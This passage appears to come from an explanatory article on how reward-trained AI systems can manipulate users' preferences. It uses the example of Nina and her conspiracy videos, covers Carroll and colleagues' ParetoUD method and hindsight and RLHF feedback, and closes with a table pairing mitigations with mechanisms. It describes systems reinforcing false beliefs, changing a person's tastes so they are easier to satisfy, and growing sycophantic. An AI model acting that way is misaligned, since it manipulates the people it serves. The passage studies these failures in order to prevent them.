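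The cautious objectives can also permit harmful influence. If Nina already believed the conspiracy theories when the app first measured her preferences, initial reward would favour showing her more of them, and persuading her again if she began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant trained on his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him from quitting. Myopic reward allows clickbait because it doesn't count the user's later disappointment.

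Carroll and colleagues propose their own method, ParetoUD, which allows only policies that every version of a person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This protects every version of Nina, but it often permits no action, and it depends on knowing what doing nothing would mean. The researchers suggest that if no useful action passes this test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

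Ordinary RLHF has been compared to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Hindsight feedback shares this weakness. It can correct a customer's false belief about a television, but it still gives full weight to the approval of someone whose wants have changed.

Nina's scores also don't show whether she would want her preferences to change. A pupil who hates maths may wish she liked it, but few people wish they believed in conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models could let people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly. An app could ask Nina beforehand whether she would like to become someone who enjoys these videos, but her answer would be useful only if she understood how they were likely to affect her.

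### Matching methods to mechanisms

| Method | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on preference shifts | Reward for making tastes easier to satisfy | Simulated users | Needs a baseline for natural change, and penalises good changes too |
| Path-specific objective | Reward gained by changing a protected part of the person's state | Simulated users | Does not prevent side effects |
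| Hindsight feedback | Approval based on false expectations | Simulated customers and a study of 200 people | Misses changed wants and outcomes that nobody sees |
| Reward for known answers | Agreement with misleading cues | Language model training | Works only where someone knows the answer |
| Limit on sycophancy | Increase in sycophancy during RLHF | Mathematical derivation | Leaves sycophancy from earlier training |
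| Penalties written during training | Bad habits that a reward model favours | Language models in counselling and creative writing | A judge has to recognise the habit |
| Survey-based ranking | Gap between what people click on and what they want | Meta's tests on over 10 million users | The feed can influence the answers, and some questions measure retention |
| ParetoUD | Conflict between a person's earlier and later preferences | Formal examples | Often permits only inaction |
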